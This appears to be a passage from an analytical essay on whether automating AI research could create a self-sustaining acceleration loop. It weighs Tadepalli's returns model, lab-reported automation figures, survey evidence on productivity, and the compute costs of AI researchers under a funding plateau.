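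Tadepalli looks at where the loop is heading rather than how strong it is now. His model divides research into tasks and separates AI learning to do more of them from AI doing more work per chip on those it can already do. A self-sustaining loop needs both kinds of progress. If AI only does more work per chip, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research, whereas learning new tasks without that improvement forces the lab to spread the same chips over more work.

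The returns to each kind of progress must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks. The second figure relies on METR's measurements of time horizons and on how long research tasks take people. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before, but he bases this on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours.

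Both central estimates meet the conditions, but the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only the efficiency condition failed. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data from before AI did much research.

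The result is sensitive to how fast research inputs grew in the past, because faster growth lowers both estimated returns. Tadepalli puts this growth at between 1.9-fold and 3.2-fold a year, and the table shows how his central estimates change when only this growth rate varies.

| Past growth in research inputs | Efficiency returns | Task returns | Are both above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× a year | 1.44 | 4.6 | Yes |
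| 2.4× a year (central estimate, lab staff) | 1.07 | 3.45 | Yes |
| 3.2× a year (includes experimental compute) | 0.80 | 2.6 | No |

The argument for a slowdown starts from the rapid growth of past inputs, which also weakens the main objection to it. That objection, that AI can replace growing budgets, depends on past progress having required little growth in inputs. At the central estimate, though, the loop would fall to the threshold if efficiency returns were only about 6% lower.

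Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, which could slow the loop even if AI labour were plentiful. But it could also miss an acceleration from AI choosing much better experiments than people do, because it counts better-than-human research judgement only as an efficiency gain.

His findings are compatible with those of Cunningham and colleagues, because the loop could be too weak in 2026 and strong enough some years later. They ask whether today's AI helps enough, while he asks whether the loop would eventually be strong enough if recent trends continued and AI did nearly all research tasks.

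### What the labs report

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, and put the share in March at 1%. Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it.

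This measures who does the work, not how much faster research goes. In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do 26% of tasks and computing power to run it were unlimited, the lab's research labour would be worth at most 2.2 times as much as before. With labour weighted at one third, total research effort would rise at most 1.3-fold. If AI could do half of the tasks, the limits would be about 6-fold for labour and 1.8-fold for total effort. These figures leave out the help Claude gives people with the other tasks, but they show how much the remaining human work can limit research progress.

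Anthropic has already run into such a limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produced so much code that human review became the constraint.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, while the amount of text its agents processed and produced grew about 22-fold. The compute share is an input to research, and OpenAI says that these numbers do not measure research progress on their own.

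OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff. This does not mean that the research workforce had quadrupled, because an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those that agents completed successfully still needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but researchers also had much more computing power.

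METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the value of the work they produced. Across three versions of the question, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The median estimate for speed was higher, at 3 times, probably because people use AI for extra tasks that would not have been worth doing without it. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the chart adds little to the project.

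Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR recruited many respondents through its own contacts and public lists, and few of them worked at the leading labs. In an earlier METR experiment, developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own employees, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. A true gain of 2-fold over the 16 points that Cunningham and colleagues considered would be about 4% per point, well below their 15%.

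A controlled experiment would be more reliable, but such experiments have become hard to run. METR (2026) found that some developers avoided finishing tasks they had been told to do without AI. Others struggled to report how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. About a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains,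 The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI help might have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. That help may also have become more important between the two statements. But Google's report of a steady trend is evidence against a loop that was already speeding up progress by October, and it is the only one of these reports based on the pace of progress itself.

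### AI researchers need chips too

AI systems that do research need no salary, but they run on chips that the lab could use for experiments, training or paying customers. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that is about $150,000 a year for the median researcher and $1.75 million for a heavy user. The larger sum exceeds the roughly $1.3 million that Anthropic pays its average employee, although running the agents probably costs OpenAI less than its list prices.

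A lab on a flat budget could move chips from experiments to running AI researchers. If it doubled their share of R&D compute from Anthropic's estimated 12% to 24%, the rest of R&D would lose about a seventh of its compute. This might be worthwhile, but the lab cannot repeat it many times, and OpenAI's 100-fold rise could not continue for another six months.

Other research readily takes up spare chips, as OpenAI found in August. After the company put new security restrictions on its Astra models, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers shifted to other models, replacing about 85% of the lost use. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. Similarly, in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, only computing power limits the pace, The Decoder reports.

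Labs already own or rent a great many chips, and they would still have them during a plateau. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. A shortage of chips would then limit AI labour much less than it limits experiments.

Efficiency gains would also let existing chips do more AI work. OpenAI says in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that its mid-range GPT-5.6 model matches GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. Better algorithms have recently cut the computing power needed to reach a given score on science questions about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the same chips could do 100 times as much AI work after four years. But that rate comes from a period when research budgets were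 growing fast. It would slow during a plateau unless AI systems contributed enough to research on their own efficiency to sustain it.

Labs' spending on AI labour gives another estimate of the loop's strength. Anthropic's spending on it, 12% of R&D compute, would be about 9% of its research budget if computing power makes up three quarters of the total. Older research that Cunningham and colleagues use suggests that one point on the capability index is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI labour. Weighted by that 9% budget share, one point adds only about 1.4% to 2.7% to research effort, which puts f between 0.1 and 0.2 if r is 1.

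To reach the 15% threshold by this method, a lab would have to spend at least half, and perhaps all, of its research budget on AI labour. The trade-off between better AI and more AI comes from 2023 data, so may be out of date. Budgets can also lag behind what the technology makes worthwhile, as the sudden growth at OpenAI suggests. Still, labs would probably spend far more on AI researchers if adding them already sped up research as much as the loop requires.

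Better AI could also earn more revenue, which would pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second feedback loop makes self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach. A funding plateau stops this loop, at least until customers or investors respond to the better products.

### How much would partial help be worth?

The table compares different strengths of the loop when staff and chips stop growing. It assumes that efficiency had been tripling every year until then, that r is 1, and that the loop's strength stays constant.

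| Strength of the loop (f) | Efficiency gain in year 5 | Total gain over five years (λ = β = 1) | Total gain over five years (λ = β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 1.2× | 6.5× | 14× |
| 0.2 | 1.2× | 8.2× | 18× |
| 0.6 | 1.4× | 18× | 41× |
| 0.8 | 1.7× | 41× | 80× |
| 1 (self-sustaining) | 3.0× | 243× | 243× |

At 0.2, the upper estimate from Anthropic's spending, AI help makes little difference. At 0.6, the value if the fourfold productivity gain is accurate, AI help nearly triples the five-year total when λ and β are 1, but the lab would still make only about 2.6 years' worth of progress in that time. Progress slows in every row except the last.

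Chips would still get cheaper if the budget stayed flat, and the loop would amplify the effect on efficiency. If cheaper chips raise research effort about 22% a year and r is 1, efficiency eventually grows by a factor of 1.2 a year without AI help, 1.3 if f is 0.2 and 1.6 if f is 0.6. The lab would never return to tripling efficiency every year unless the loop became stronger.

The result is very different if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They do not think productivity gains have reached the necessary level yet, but they expect newer systems to be close. They add that long training runs could slow the feedback loop.

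The loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken. AI is likely to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster. If such work accounts for half the cost of training a model, making it free would only halve the total cost. Some methods also have limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast. A lab might therefore see a burst of progress that ends once the remaining gains depend on work AI cannot speed up, such as finding a better basic design.

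The timing of a plateau matters because the loop gets stronger as AI learns to do more of the research. A plateau while f is 0.2 slows progress and delays the point at which AI could sustain the loop, but software progress may barely slow if funding levels off after f has passed 1. Forecasts of when that will happen vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.
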